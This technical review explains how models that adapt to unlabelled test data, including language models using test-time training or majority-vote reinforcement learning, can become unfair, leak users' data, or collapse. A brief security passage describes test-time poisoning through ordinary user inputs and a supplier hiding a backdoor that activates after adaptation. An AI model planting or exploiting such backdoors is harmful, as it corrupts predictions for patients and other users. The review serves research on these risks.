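# Fairness, privacy and security of models that keep updating on unlabelled test data

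## How a deployed model learns from unlabelled inputs

Test-time adaptation (TTA) methods update a trained model's parameters while it is in use, to keep its predictions accurate when conditions change after deployment. The model adjusts to the inputs users submit, without being given the correct answers and usually without access to its original training data. Research on TTA grew quickly from around 2020, mostly on image classifiers, and has since spread to speech recognition and large language models.

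Unlike a conventional classifier, one that keeps adapting may answer the same input differently on Monday and on Friday, because the inputs in between have changed it. How it treats one person therefore depends partly on what other people submitted, and the questions of fairness, privacy and security all arise from that dependence.

A hypothetical hospital uses an image classifier to flag chest X-rays with signs of pneumonia. The developers trained the classifier on images from one make of scanner, and the hospital then buys a different make. The new images have different contrast and noise, and the classifier starts to misread lungs it would previously have read correctly. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, give X-ray images and tissue slides from different acquisition systems as examples of this familiar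 problem, and Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, list imaging devices in different hospitals.

Researchers call such a difference between training data and data in use a distribution shift. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, sort shifts by which part of the relation between inputs x and labels y has moved:

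- In a covariate shift the inputs change but the right label for a given input does not. The new scanner is roughly of this kind.
- In a label shift the mix of labels changes, as when pneumonia becomes more common in winter.
- In a conditional shift the mix of labels stays put while the appearance of a given label changes.
- In a concept shift the inputs stay the same but their labels change, for instance because radiologists adopt a stricter definition of the disease.

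Most TTA methods address covariate shift. No TTA method can correct for a pure concept shift, because it doesn't change how the unlabelled images look.

The hospital could instead collect diagnoses for the new images and retrain the model, but that takes time, and patients keep arriving. The vendor may also have withheld the training data. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) give bandwidth, privacy and profit as reasons why a model might be distributed without its data. Their method, *Tent* (short for test entropy), needs only the incoming images and the source model, which is the model as its developers trained and deployed it. Most methods in this field derive from Tent.

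### One update, step by step

Adaptation with Tent runs as a loop.

1. A batch of inputs arrives, say 64 X-rays from the new scanner, none with a diagnosis attached.
2. The model computes a probability for each possible answer to each image, and the hospital receives these predictions.
3. The software computes a loss, a number to make smaller, from the predictions alone. Because no correct answers enter the calculation, the loss is "unsupervised".
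4. The software works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each adaptable parameter, and shifts those parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. Tent adapts less than 1% of the model's parameters and freezes the rest.
5. The next batch meets the changed model.

By default, Tent predicts on each batch before updating the model, so the gradient step does not change the current batch's predictions. The patients whose X-rays drove the update already have their results, so the update helps or harms later patients. An operator can run the batch through the model again after the update, but this requires extra computation.

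Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy*, write the general rule in a form that covers most current methods:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{x_i \in B_t} w_i\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_i,\theta_t)$$

Here θ stands for the adaptable parameters, B for the batch at time t, and ℓ for the unsupervised loss. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction of fastest increase in the loss, so the update subtracts it to reduce the loss. (The diagram of the update in *Tent* prints a plus sign, which would raise the loss.) The learning rate η sets the length of the step. The weight w, between 0 and 1, lets a method discount or ignore an input.

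### Entropy minimisation

Tent's loss is the entropy of the prediction, a measure of how undecided the model is:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where p with subscript c is the probability the model gives to answer c. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of answers, when all are equally likely. Minimising it makes the model more confident. It does not follow that the model becomes more correct, and the two-class case shows why.

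Suppose the X-ray model chooses only between pneumonia and no pneumonia. For each image it computes one number, the logit z, and turns it into a probability of pneumonia with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). A positive z gives a probability above one half and hence the answer "pneumonia"; a negative z gives the opposite answer. The entropy is H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is ln((1 − p)/p), which equals −z, and the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). The chain rule then gives

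$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p), \qquad z_{\text{new}} = z + \eta\,z\,p(1-p) = z\,[\,1+\eta\,p(1-p)\,]$$

The factor in square brackets is always greater than one, so each step moves the logit further from zero unless it is exactly zero. The formula does not use the true diagnosis. For example, an image with z = 0.4 has a 60% probability of pneumonia, and a step with η = 1 raises z to about 0.50 and the probability to 62%. This improves the prediction if the patient has pneumonia, but otherwise makes the model slightly more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

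The push is zero at z = 0, peaks when the model gives its answer a probability of about 82%, and fades as that probability approaches 100%.

Real updates change parameters that all images share, and this is how one patient's image reaches another's result. To a first approximation, an update driven by image i moves the logit of image j by

$$\eta\,z_i\,p_i(1-p_i)\,(\nabla_\theta z_i\cdot\nabla_\theta z_j)$$

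The last factor is large and positive when changes to the adaptable parameters affect the two logits in much the same way. The model's prediction for image j then moves towards its current answer for image i, whether or not that answer is correct for j.

*WISE-ATTA* (2026), a paper on when to request labels for an adapting model, motivates the entropy loss with the assumption that many shifts make a model less confident without changing which class it predicts. If noise from the new scanner has pulled most logits towards zero but left them on the correct side, pushing them further from zero undoes part of the damage. Wang and colleagues found that, on artificially corrupted photographs, predictions with lower entropy were wrong less often and heavier corruption raised entropy.

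However, updating on a confident prediction can harm the model. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) analyses a linear two-class model and calls an input harmful if updating on it narrows the gap between the two classes' average logits. A highly confident prediction can meet that condition when it relies on a feature that correlated with the label in training but no longer does. For example, an X-ray classifier might have learned to recognise the portable scanner used for the sickest patients. Its prediction would have low entropy, but the update would strengthen its reliance on the scanner.

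### Recomputed batch normalisation statistics

A cheaper signal needs no loss at all. Inside a neural network each layer passes numbers, called activations, to the next, and many image models rescale them on the way. A batch normalisation layer applies

$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations, and γ and β are a scale and a shift learned in training. In a conventional deployed model all four are constants. If the new scanner makes every image darker, the stored μ no longer centres the activations, and every later layer receives numbers outside its usual range. The repair is to recompute μ and σ from the test batch.

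A small batch gives a poor estimate, so Schneider and colleagues blend the statistics of the source data (subscript s) with those of the test batch (subscript t):

$$\lambda = \frac{N}{N+n}, \qquad \mu_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,\mu_s + (1-\lambda)\,\mu_t, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,\sigma_s^2 + (1-\lambda)\,\sigma_t^2$$

Here λ is the share of the weight that the old statistics keep, n is the number of images in the batch, and N is the number of images the old statistics count as. With N = 16 and n = 8, the old statistics keep two thirds of the weight. The ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, to ordinary photographs. On this benchmark, a standard network called ResNet-50 classified 39.2% of the images correctly without adaptation, 48.6% with blended statistics from batches of eight, and 50.7% when adaptation used all the images with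 the same corruption.

When a model recomputes its batch normalisation statistics from each test batch, a patient's result depends on which other X-rays are in the batch, even if the software never takes a gradient step. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) identified batch normalisation layers as a main source of instability, because the estimated statistics are inaccurate when a batch is small, mixes several kinds of distribution shift or contains mostly one class. Layer normalisation, common in newer architectures, does not depend on how inputs are batched.

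Tent discards the stored μ and σ, estimates new ones from each batch, and adjusts γ and β by gradient descent to minimise entropy.

### Pseudo-labels

A pseudo-label is the model's own prediction, used as if it were the correct label. The software takes the most probable answer ŷ and lowers −ln p(ŷ | x), as in ordinary training with an expert's label. In the two-class case, the update raises an image's logit z by η(1 − p) if z is positive. This change is largest, about η/2, near z = 0, where the model is least sure and entropy minimisation barely changes the logit.

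Most methods therefore screen the labels by accepting only predictions above a confidence threshold or giving doubtful ones less weight. Liang and colleagues also describe ways of cleaning the labels first, such as assigning each image to the class whose typical features are nearest to its own, or taking a vote among similar images.

Wang and colleagues compared the three signals on two benchmarks of corrupted small photographs, CIFAR-10-C with ten classes and CIFAR-100-C with a hundred, at the heaviest level of corruption. The error rates were:

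| Adaptation | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| Recomputed statistics only | 17.3% | 42.6% |
| Recomputed statistics and pseudo-labels | 15.7% | 41.2% |
| Recomputed statistics and entropy (Tent) | 14.3% | 37.3% |

Most of the gain came from the statistics, and the entropy step added three to five points. The models in this comparison could adapt on the test images before giving their final answers, which is not possible when a hospital reads X-rays as they arrive.

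### What later methods added to Tent

Four successors recur throughout the literature, and Li and colleagues still took them, together with Tent, as the representative methods in 2026.

*Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces EATA, which skips inputs with high entropy and inputs whose predictions resemble the running average of earlier ones. It also penalises changes to parameters that matter for the original kind of data. SAR (Niu and colleagues, 2023) also drops high-entropy inputs, and it favours parameter settings where small changes barely affect the entropy. It restores the source parameters when average entropy falls so low that it suggests collapse, where the model gives one or a few answers to almost every input. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* introduces DeYO ("Destroy Your Object"), which scrambles the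 shapes in an image and favours inputs whose predicted answer becomes less probable as a result, since those predictions relied on the object and not the background. *COME* (Zhang, Bian and colleagues, 2024) adds an "I do not know" option to the entropy loss, so that the model can reduce the loss without committing to a class.

Current methods still build on this approach. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR with constraints on the model's internal features, and according to *WISE-ATTA*, most methods still learn only from low-entropy inputs. This filter removes uncertain predictions but lets confident errors through. EATA also gives more weight to inputs with lower entropy, so a confident error counts for more than a less confident correct prediction.

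### When the model resets, and who shares it

The loss determines how an input changes the model. The operator makes two further choices that determine how long the change lasts and whom it affects.

Under episodic adaptation, the model returns to its source parameters at set points, which may be after every input, after every batch, or at each known change of conditions, such as the day the hospital installs a scanner. *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech-recognition method that adapts to one recording, transcribes it and resets. If the model resets after every batch, the software has to predict again between the update and the reset, or the update will not affect any predictions.

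Continual adaptation never resets on schedule. *GoTTA be Diverse* (2026) gives the usual formulation, in which each update starts from the parameters that the previous one left behind. Written out, the parameters after T batches are

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Delta_t(\theta_t)$$

where each Δ is the averaged gradient from one batch. The software computed every term on a model that earlier terms had already changed. Subtracting one patient's contribution afterwards therefore does not recover the model that would have existed without that patient.

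Resetting a model discards what it has learned from earlier inputs, which is the argument for letting it run without resets. But *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) identifies two problems with long runs: the model forgets conditions it handled before, and errors in its pseudo-labels build on one another. In experiments by Li and colleagues on heavily corrupted ImageNet-C images, a model without updates was right 55.0% of the time. Tent reached 63.0% when it was reset between types of corruption and 60.8% when it ran through all 15 types without a reset. Resetting between types requires somebody to know when the conditions change, and in a hospital nobody may notice that a detector has begun to degrade.

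The other choice is whether all users share one adapting model or each has a separate copy. The standard formulation has one model and one stream of inputs, and leaves open whose inputs the stream carries. Separate copies need not take much storage, since Tent alters under 1% of the parameters and the copies can have the rest in common. Each copy sees fewer inputs, though, and so learns more slowly and from noisier estimates. The combination of the two choices decides whose inputs can influence a given prediction:

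| | One shared model | One copy per user |
|---|---|---|
| Reset after every input | Only the input itself | Only the input itself |
| Reset after every batch | Everyone in the same batch | The same user's inputs in that batch |
| Reset at known changes | Everyone since the last reset | The same user since the last reset |
| No reset (continual) | Everyone who has ever used it | The same user's whole history |

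A "user" can be a patient, a ward or a hospital. Giving each hospital its own copy of the model isolates hospitals from one another, but not the patients within a hospital, who still share a copy.

### Language models

Large language models can now also change their parameters during use, and two approaches dominate this fast-growing line of work. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) counted 87 papers in the area and described it largely as test-time adaptation rediscovered for language models.

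Test-time training gives the model a practice task that needs no human labels. The early version for images, which Xiao and Snoek place among the field's founding works, required developers to build this task into the original training. A common task was guessing how far a picture had been rotated. A language model can practise predicting each word of its prompt from the words before it, because the prompt contains the right answers. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this task to update one matrix in the standard building blocks of an existing model as it reads. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) uses a related signal, the internal state that the model computes at the next position, and improved four released models by 2.9 to 4.1 points on a benchmark of long texts.

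Test-time reinforcement learning resembles pseudo-labelling. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model answers the same question 64 times, the software takes the most frequent answer as correct, and an update makes the model more likely to give that answer. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, this raised the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model from 12.9% to 40.2% without labels.

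Majority voting has the weakness that the two-class formula exposed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, consider questions with two possible answers. Extra samples make the majority more likely to be right if the model answers correctly more than half the time, and more likely to be wrong if it answers correctly less than half the time. At a 40% chance of a correct answer, their bound implies that the majority errs at least 73% of the time with 65 samples and more than 99% with 255. Without outside supervision, there is generally no way to tell which case applies. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer then earns rewards and gains a larger share of the vote from round to round.

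### Measures of fairness, and the meaning of privacy and security

Fairness has several competing definitions. Here, A is a patient's group, Y is the true diagnosis and Ŷ is the prediction, where a value of 1 for Y or Ŷ means pneumonia.

Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group, so that P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is equal for all groups a. Equalised odds requires equal error rates, so the model must flag the same share of each group among patients who have pneumonia, and the same share of each group among patients who do not. This means that P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) must be equal across groups for y = 1 and for y = 0. The two criteria can conflict. If 20% of older patients and 5% of younger ones have pneumonia, a flawless classifier satisfies equalised odds but misses demographic parity by 15 percentage points. A group gap is the difference between groups in whichever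 rate is being compared.

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group for which the model does worst. It can reveal harm that doesn't show up in the average. Suppose adaptation raises accuracy from 80% to 88% for a group that makes up nine tenths of patients, and lowers it from 75% to 65% for the remaining tenth. Overall accuracy rises from 79.5% to 85.7%, while worst-group accuracy drops by ten points. In machine-learning papers, the groups are often not groups of people. Waterbirds, the benchmark that *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* uses, sorts photographs into four groups by the class of bird and the background behind it, so results on it apply to demographic groups only by analogy.

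A hospital can check demographic parity using only its model's predictions and patients' group membership, but it needs true diagnoses to check equalised odds or worst-group accuracy. If it adapts the model because it has no labels, it also cannot tell which groups the adaptation harms unless it collects some.

An adapting model poses a privacy risk to the people in its original training data, as it would without adaptation. Adaptation also puts at risk the people whose inputs drive the updates because, as Li and colleagues point out, the parameters come to depend on all past inputs. An attacker might use membership inference to work out whether a particular patient's X-ray contributed to an update. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much replacing any one record can change the probabilities of an algorithm's outputs.

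Security concerns people who submit harmful inputs on purpose. An attacker who alters an X-ray can make a fixed model misread that X-ray. If the model adapts, the attacker can also attempt test-time poisoning, which means submitting inputs designed to make the model misread other people's X-rays. The attacker needs only ordinary user access to change the parameters, and a shared model without resets uses the changed parameters for every later patient.

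## What published evaluations test, and why they leave out fairness, privacy and security

A hospital deciding whether to let its X-ray classifier adapt needs to know whether accuracy recovers, whether it recovers for every group of patients, whether the updates expose anybody's data, and whether a hostile user can corrupt them. Published evaluations of test-time adaptation (TTA) mostly measure accuracy. In a typical paper, researchers take a trained image classifier, distort the test photographs, run several adaptation methods and report average accuracy.

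In their survey, Liang and colleagues list CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C among the usual test sets, along with sets of artistic renditions and of photographs that classifiers often misclassify. Xiao and Snoek, who surveyed more than 400 papers, place subpopulation problems, the category closest to demographic differences, under conditional shift. Far fewer methods address conditional shift than covariate shift.

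Liang and colleagues conclude that TTA methods focus on robustness and ignore "fairness, security, privacy, and explainability". They add that researchers have not thoroughly studied accuracy on the class a model handles worst. A class is an answer the model can give, such as "pneumonia", so even worst-class figures would not show how well a method works for older patients.

### What the benchmarks measure

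Benchmarks run many methods under the same conditions. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues) introduced TTAB, a general benchmark. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedSeg-TTA for medical segmentation, the task of outlining an organ or tumour in an image. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) tested methods under time limits.

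Researchers have also begun to adapt models for tabular data, which are rows of recorded facts such as age, blood pressure and income. *AdapTable* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024), *Fully Test-time Adaptation for Tabular Data* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and *Prior-free Tabular Test-time Adaptation* (He and Shi) each propose a method and compare it with existing ones.

| Evaluation | Data and setting | What it measures | Demographic groups, data leakage, hostile inputs |
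|---|---|---|---|
| TTAB (Zhao and colleagues) | Nine methods, many kinds of distribution shift, two protocols | Effects of tuning, source model and type of shift | None in the stated design |
| MedSeg-TTA (Yu and colleagues) | Twenty methods, seven types of medical image | Overlap with the reference outline (Dice) and distance between boundaries (HD95) | Some shifts involve a new population; no group comparison among the stated measures |
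| Tempora (Sreeram and colleagues) | Eleven methods on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2 | Accuracy and delay | None in the stated design |
| AdapTable (Kim and colleagues) | Six tabular datasets | Balanced accuracy and macro F1 | Race, poverty or insurance defines three of the shifts; no group comparison in the main results |
| FTAT (Zhou and colleagues) | Six tabular datasets | Three performance metrics | None in the abstract |
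| PFT3A (He and Shi) | Tabular data, with no access to source data or source label frequencies | Performance under label and feature shift | None in the abstract |

These benchmarks have made evaluation more realistic in other ways. Zhao and colleagues found that good settings, such as the learning rate, are very difficult to choose because each update depends on the batches before it, and that the benefit of adaptation varies greatly with the quality of the source model. According to Liang and colleagues, researchers often choose the settings that score best on the test data, which requires labels that a hospital would not have. Published accuracy may therefore be higher than the method would achieve in use.

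Sreeram and colleagues compared nine methods on ImageNet-C, first with unlimited time and then under 16 timing scenarios, such as a fixed deadline for each batch. CMF won most often without time limits but lost 211 of the 240 timed comparisons. Since time limits changed the accuracy ranking this much, there is little reason to assume that the ranking would hold if evaluations also measured gaps between groups or privacy.

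Of the three benchmarks, MedSeg-TTA comes closest to testing a demographic shift. Its brain-tumour test takes a model trained on 1,350 cases from a large international collection and tests it on 60 cases from sub-Saharan Africa. The scanners, imaging protocols and patients all differ, so the results cannot separate the effect of the population from that of the equipment. Splitting the 60 cases by sex and age would also leave very few patients in each group. Yu and colleagues forbid "implicit information leakage", by which they mean source data or labels contaminating the experiment, not what an attacker could learn about a patient.

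Other benchmarks cover a wider range of conditions. Sreeram and colleagues describe BoTTA, which tests methods on limited data and changing streams, and UniTTA, which models 36 kinds of stream. TTA-VLM, a benchmark for models that match images with text, measures calibration as well as accuracy.

Security has been studied more than fairness or privacy, although mostly outside these benchmarks. In the 2023 version of their survey, Liang and colleagues said that TTA research had addressed "robustness against different attacks". Their examples use adaptation as a defence, such as by cleaning a manipulated image before the model classifies it. The later version adds a threat to the adapted model itself, in which a malicious supplier can hide a backdoor in the source model and exploit it after the customer has adapted the model. Several other teams have built and tested poisoning attacks that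 work through ordinary user inputs.

### Tabular data, where the groups are known

Evaluators can often measure gaps between groups directly in tabular data, because the rows include race, sex or age. AdapTable's six datasets come from TableShift, a collection of 15 prediction tasks assembled from public sources (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*). Seven of the tasks separate training from test data by a personal characteristic or circumstance: race, disability, poverty, education, body mass index or, in two cases, type of health insurance.

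The diabetes task uses a large US telephone survey, with race and sex among the model's inputs. The model trains on White non-Hispanic respondents and then predicts diabetes for everyone else. Gardner and colleagues chose this split because health studies have tended to over-represent white Americans. The best-tuned conventional model was 4.5 percentage points less accurate for the other respondents. In a task that trains on people without disabilities and tests on people with them, the drop was 14.5 points. These "shift gaps" are also differences in accuracy between groups of people, but they were measured on models that do not adapt.

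Kim and colleagues tested adaptation on the diabetes task, among others. Their main table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on people with diabetes and its accuracy on people without it. Their neural network scored 55.2% without adaptation. Tent lowered this to 55.0% and SAR to 53.4%. AdapTable's own correction raised the score of a different model, based on decision trees, from 65.0% to 74.2%.

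These figures give a partial answer about race. In TableShift's split, the test population contains no White non-Hispanic respondents, so Tent did almost nothing for the people left out of the training data, and SAR made the model slightly worse for them. The figures do not show how well the adapted models perform for White non-Hispanic respondents, so the gap between the groups after adaptation cannot be calculated from them. They also pool all other racial and ethnic groups, so a gain for one could hide a loss for another.

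The task on children's blood lead levels, which separates children by poverty level, shows how much the choice of measure matters. The unadapted network, Tent, EATA and SAR all scored 50.0% on balanced accuracy and 47.9% on macro F1, a measure that gives the rare and the common answer equal weight. A model that predicts a normal lead level for every child would get exactly these scores if about 92% of the children were below the threshold. It would have an ordinary accuracy of about 92% but miss every child with raised lead. AdapTable raised the tree-based model's balanced accuracy from 50.0% to 62.8%.

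AdapTable gives a particular reason to want results by group. It leaves the model's parameters alone and adjusts the predictions towards its estimate of how common each answer is in the current batch. Suppose that 10% of the patients in the training data had pneumonia. A test batch holds equal numbers of older patients, 20% of whom have it, and younger patients, 5% of whom do, so the rate in the batch is 12.5%. The standard correction, which AdapTable refines, multiplies every patient's odds of pneumonia by the same factor:

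$$\frac{0.125/0.875}{0.10/0.90} \approx 1.29$$

If the model ignores age and the two groups differ only in their rates, the odds should be multiplied by 2.25 for older patients and by 0.47 for younger ones. The correction raises the younger patients' odds by 29% when it should more than halve them, yet an average score over the batch could still improve.

Kim and colleagues know that groups can differ in this way. They explain why tabular data are difficult by pointing out that men and women with the same cholesterol, blood pressure, age and smoking history have different risks of cardiovascular disease. But they do not report their main results separately for men and women. The abstracts by Zhou and colleagues and by He and Shi do not include a group comparison either.

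Face recognition is a partial exception. In *Lightweight Test-time Adaptation for Robust Out-of-distribution Face Recognition in Web Services*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 700 photographs of 70 older Korean celebrities because existing test sets contain few elderly East Asian people. They corrupted the photographs, applied a simplified form of Tent that only recomputes batch normalisation statistics, and reported accuracy gains of up to 41.5% under the most severe corruptions. This is evidence that adaptation can help an under-represented group. It is harder to judge whether it helps that group as much as others, because the photographs differ in kind from those in existing test sets and most of the celebrities wear at least light make-up.

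Group gaps, leakage and hostile inputs are not part of the standard comparison, so a reader cannot take a high rank as evidence about any of them. This conclusion rests on a handful of benchmarks and tabular papers, which cannot establish that nobody has measured group gaps in an adapting model. Such results may be in an appendix, a medical journal or a vendor's private tests, and Liang and colleagues list fair image retrieval among the applications of TTA.

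### Possible reasons for the gap

ImageNet-C and similar datasets label objects and carry no demographic attributes, so researchers cannot use them to compare results for older and younger patients. This largely explains why papers on image classification omit fairness, but not why papers on tabular data do. It also does not explain the neglect of privacy, because an attacker can attempt membership inference whatever the images show. Li and colleagues, for example, ran their privacy experiments on ImageNet-C.

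Convention is probably a bigger reason that evaluations leave out fairness, privacy and security. Sreeram and colleagues observe that TTA research mostly tests on corruptions and describe mean accuracy as the usual score. They built Tempora to challenge that practice, yet their main experiments still use ImageNet-C so that readers can compare the results directly with earlier work. Anyone proposing a new method faces the same pressure to produce comparable results, and results on a measure that no earlier paper reports can't be compared with earlier work.

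The lack of labels and group information is another explanation for why fairness goes unmeasured, but it applies much more to hospitals than to researchers. A hospital using TTA has no labels and usually doesn't know anyone's group, which makes fairness hard to measure. Researchers have the correct labels, which they hide from the adapting model and use afterwards to calculate accuracy. They could do the same with race or sex wherever the dataset records it.

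Research on fairness under distribution shift already relaxes the assumption. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022) considers developers who know each person's group in the new data but not the correct label. It also identifies a problem for audits of adapting models. If a model collapses and answers "no pneumonia" for everyone, its error rates are the same in every group, so it satisfies equalised odds perfectly. The paper therefore adds a second measure, the variance in accuracy across subsets defined by both group and true label. The collapsed model's accuracy is 0 in every subset with pneumonia and 1 in every subset without it. With two groups of patients, its variance is 0.25, compared with 0 for a flawless model.

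Evaluations also leave out fairness, privacy and security partly because separate research communities study them. Han, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe the topics they survey, which include robustness, privacy and security, as "commonly isolated research problems". Xiao and Snoek drew their yearly counts of TTA papers from seven general AI and computer-vision conferences, which would miss work at specialist meetings on fairness or security. These communities do overlap. *Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2023), which aims to improve the trade-off between fairness and accuracy using a few unlabelled test samples, cites Tent. Evan Shelhamer, a co-author of Tent, also co-wrote the 2026 privacy paper by Li and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues presented TTAB at a workshop on trustworthy machine learning, but its abstract concerns only performance under shift,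 so robustness alone may have been enough for a paper to count as work on trustworthiness.

The last explanation is that a model that keeps changing has no single version to audit. Yet the usual accuracy score already copes with this. It counts each prediction under whichever parameters the model had at the time, and an evaluator can restrict the same count to one group:

$$\text{accuracy}_g = \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{i:\,a_i=g} \mathbf{1}\big[f_{\theta_i}(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

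Here N with subscript g is the number of people in group g, a is a person's group, y is the correct answer and f is the model with the parameters θ it had when it received input i. The term in bold is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. The result holds only for the order in which the inputs arrived, so the evaluator would have to repeat the test with several orders. Auditing an adapting model for fairness therefore takes more work than auditing a fixed one, but it is still feasible.

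### Whose privacy source-free adaptation protects

Many papers mention privacy as an advantage of TTA. Liang and colleagues note that conventional domain adaptation needs the training data and the new data at the same time, which can rule it out for medical records. Because TTA adapts the trained model without the training data, they call it "a secure and practical alternative". Kim and colleagues describe adaptation without training data as "crucial for privacy-sensitive tabular domains". Yu and colleagues write that one segmentation method works without training data "while ensuring privacy and compliance".

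These statements are about the people in the training data, who do benefit. A vendor can give the hospital a pneumonia classifier without sharing the X-rays used to train it, which removes one opportunity for those images to leak or for staff to misuse them, though the risk from the trained model itself remains.

Some TTA methods also need training data, or summaries of it, in addition to the trained model. Liang and colleagues describe methods that keep learning from a small subset of the training data during use, to stop the model from forgetting. AdapTable uses the average of each column in the training data and the frequency of each label. These summaries reveal far less than full records, but a vendor must still disclose them. He and Shi criticise earlier tabular methods for assuming access to the training data or prior knowledge about it, and designed their own method to need neither.

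None of this protects the patients whose X-rays are used to update the model after deployment. AdapTable shows that one patient's data can affect later predictions even when the parameters stay fixed, because its running estimate of label frequencies carries information from one batch to the next.

Seo and colleagues go further than the other papers and write that adaptation restores accuracy "while preserving user privacy". In a face-recognition service, the new batch normalisation statistics come from the users' own faces. The claim is easier to defend if each person's phone runs its own copy of the model, because the photographs can then stay on the phone and nobody else receives the adapted model. If one camera at a building entrance serves everybody, the statistics combine many people's faces.

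Li and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that they raise the privacy of test data "for the first time", and that the risks had "gone unnoticed" in earlier work on test-time updates. Liang and colleagues had listed privacy among the neglected goals in 2023, but did not explain whose data were at risk. Li and colleagues explain that the updates could expose medical images, faces or locations because other people may inspect, query or share the adapted model. If their account of the literature is right, researchers presented TTA as suitable for sensitive data for about six years before anyone examined what the updates might disclose.

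## When updating raises accuracy and when it destroys it

Test-time adaptation can restore much of the accuracy that a model loses when noise or blur degrades its inputs. It helps little when the model has lost little accuracy, and on some input streams it makes the model give every patient the same answer.

### Where accuracy rises and where it falls

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested a classifier on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C (15 types of corruption at five levels of severity). They ran 10,000 images per condition in batches of 200, and started each condition from a fresh copy of the source model. Recomputing the batch normalisation statistics raised accuracy by an average of 12.2 percentage points. Tent, which also minimises entropy, raised it by an average of 13.3 points.

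| Condition | Source model | Recomputed statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest level, all corruptions | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| Heaviest level, all corruptions | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| Heaviest impulse noise (the hardest condition) | 27.1% | 63.7% | 67.0% |

Tent raised accuracy by 28.0 points on noise, 15.4 on blur, 8.4 on digital corruptions such as JPEG compression, and 5.1 on weather effects. It did worse than the source model in six conditions: the three mildest brightness changes and the mildest fog, contrast change and defocus blur. The source model was already about 90% accurate or better in these conditions, so there was little room for improvement. Tent lowered accuracy by 1.1 points at the mildest brightness change.

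Batch size mattered less than the type of corruption. On six corruptions at two severities, Tent averaged 83.8% accuracy with batches of 32, 85.1% with 128 and 84.8% with 512. Larger batches give better statistics but fewer updates for the same number of images, which may explain the slight fall from 128 to 512. With recomputed statistics alone, accuracy kept rising with batch size.

EATA, the variant of Tent that skips some inputs, stayed within 0.09 points of recomputed statistics on average. Guha Majumdar and Saha take this as a sign that filtering can leave adaptation almost inactive, but their settings probably exaggerate the effect. EATA skips inputs whose predictions are too similar to the running average of earlier predictions, and they set the limit at a cosine similarity of 0.05. With ten equally common classes, the average gives each class 10%, and every possible prediction has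 a similarity of at least 1/√10, or 0.32, to it, so the filter would reject almost everything. With 1,000 classes the minimum is 0.03, and confident predictions would pass.

Gains on medical images have been much smaller. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, adapted models to tissue slides from other hospitals, tumours of other organs, mammograms from other collections and brain scans from other centres. Tent raised balanced accuracy by an average of 0.8 points for one type of network and 0.2 for another. On the slides from other hospitals, the average combined opposite results, because Tent raised accuracy for some pairs of hospitals and lowered it for others to about 50%, which is chance level for a two-class task.

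### How collapse develops

Collapse starts from an imbalance in the model's answers, which each update can enlarge. Suppose the model gives seven of the ten X-rays in a batch a logit of −1 (no pneumonia) and the other three a logit of +1 (pneumonia). The only adaptable parameter is an offset added to every logit.

1. Entropy minimisation pushes each logit away from zero. Seven images pull the shared offset down and three pull it up, so with a learning rate of 1 the first update lowers every logit by 0.079.
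2. The three pneumonia predictions are now closer to zero, where the entropy loss exerts less force. The seven others are further from zero and pull harder.
3. If similar batches keep arriving, the three logits turn negative at the tenth update. By then each update lowers the logits by 0.147, almost twice as much as at the start.
4. All ten images now pull in the same direction, and nothing in the loss pulls back.

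If there had been five images on each side, their pulls would have cancelled. The calculation does not use the true diagnoses, so the same drift occurs whether the model wrongly favours "no pneumonia" or most patients really are healthy.

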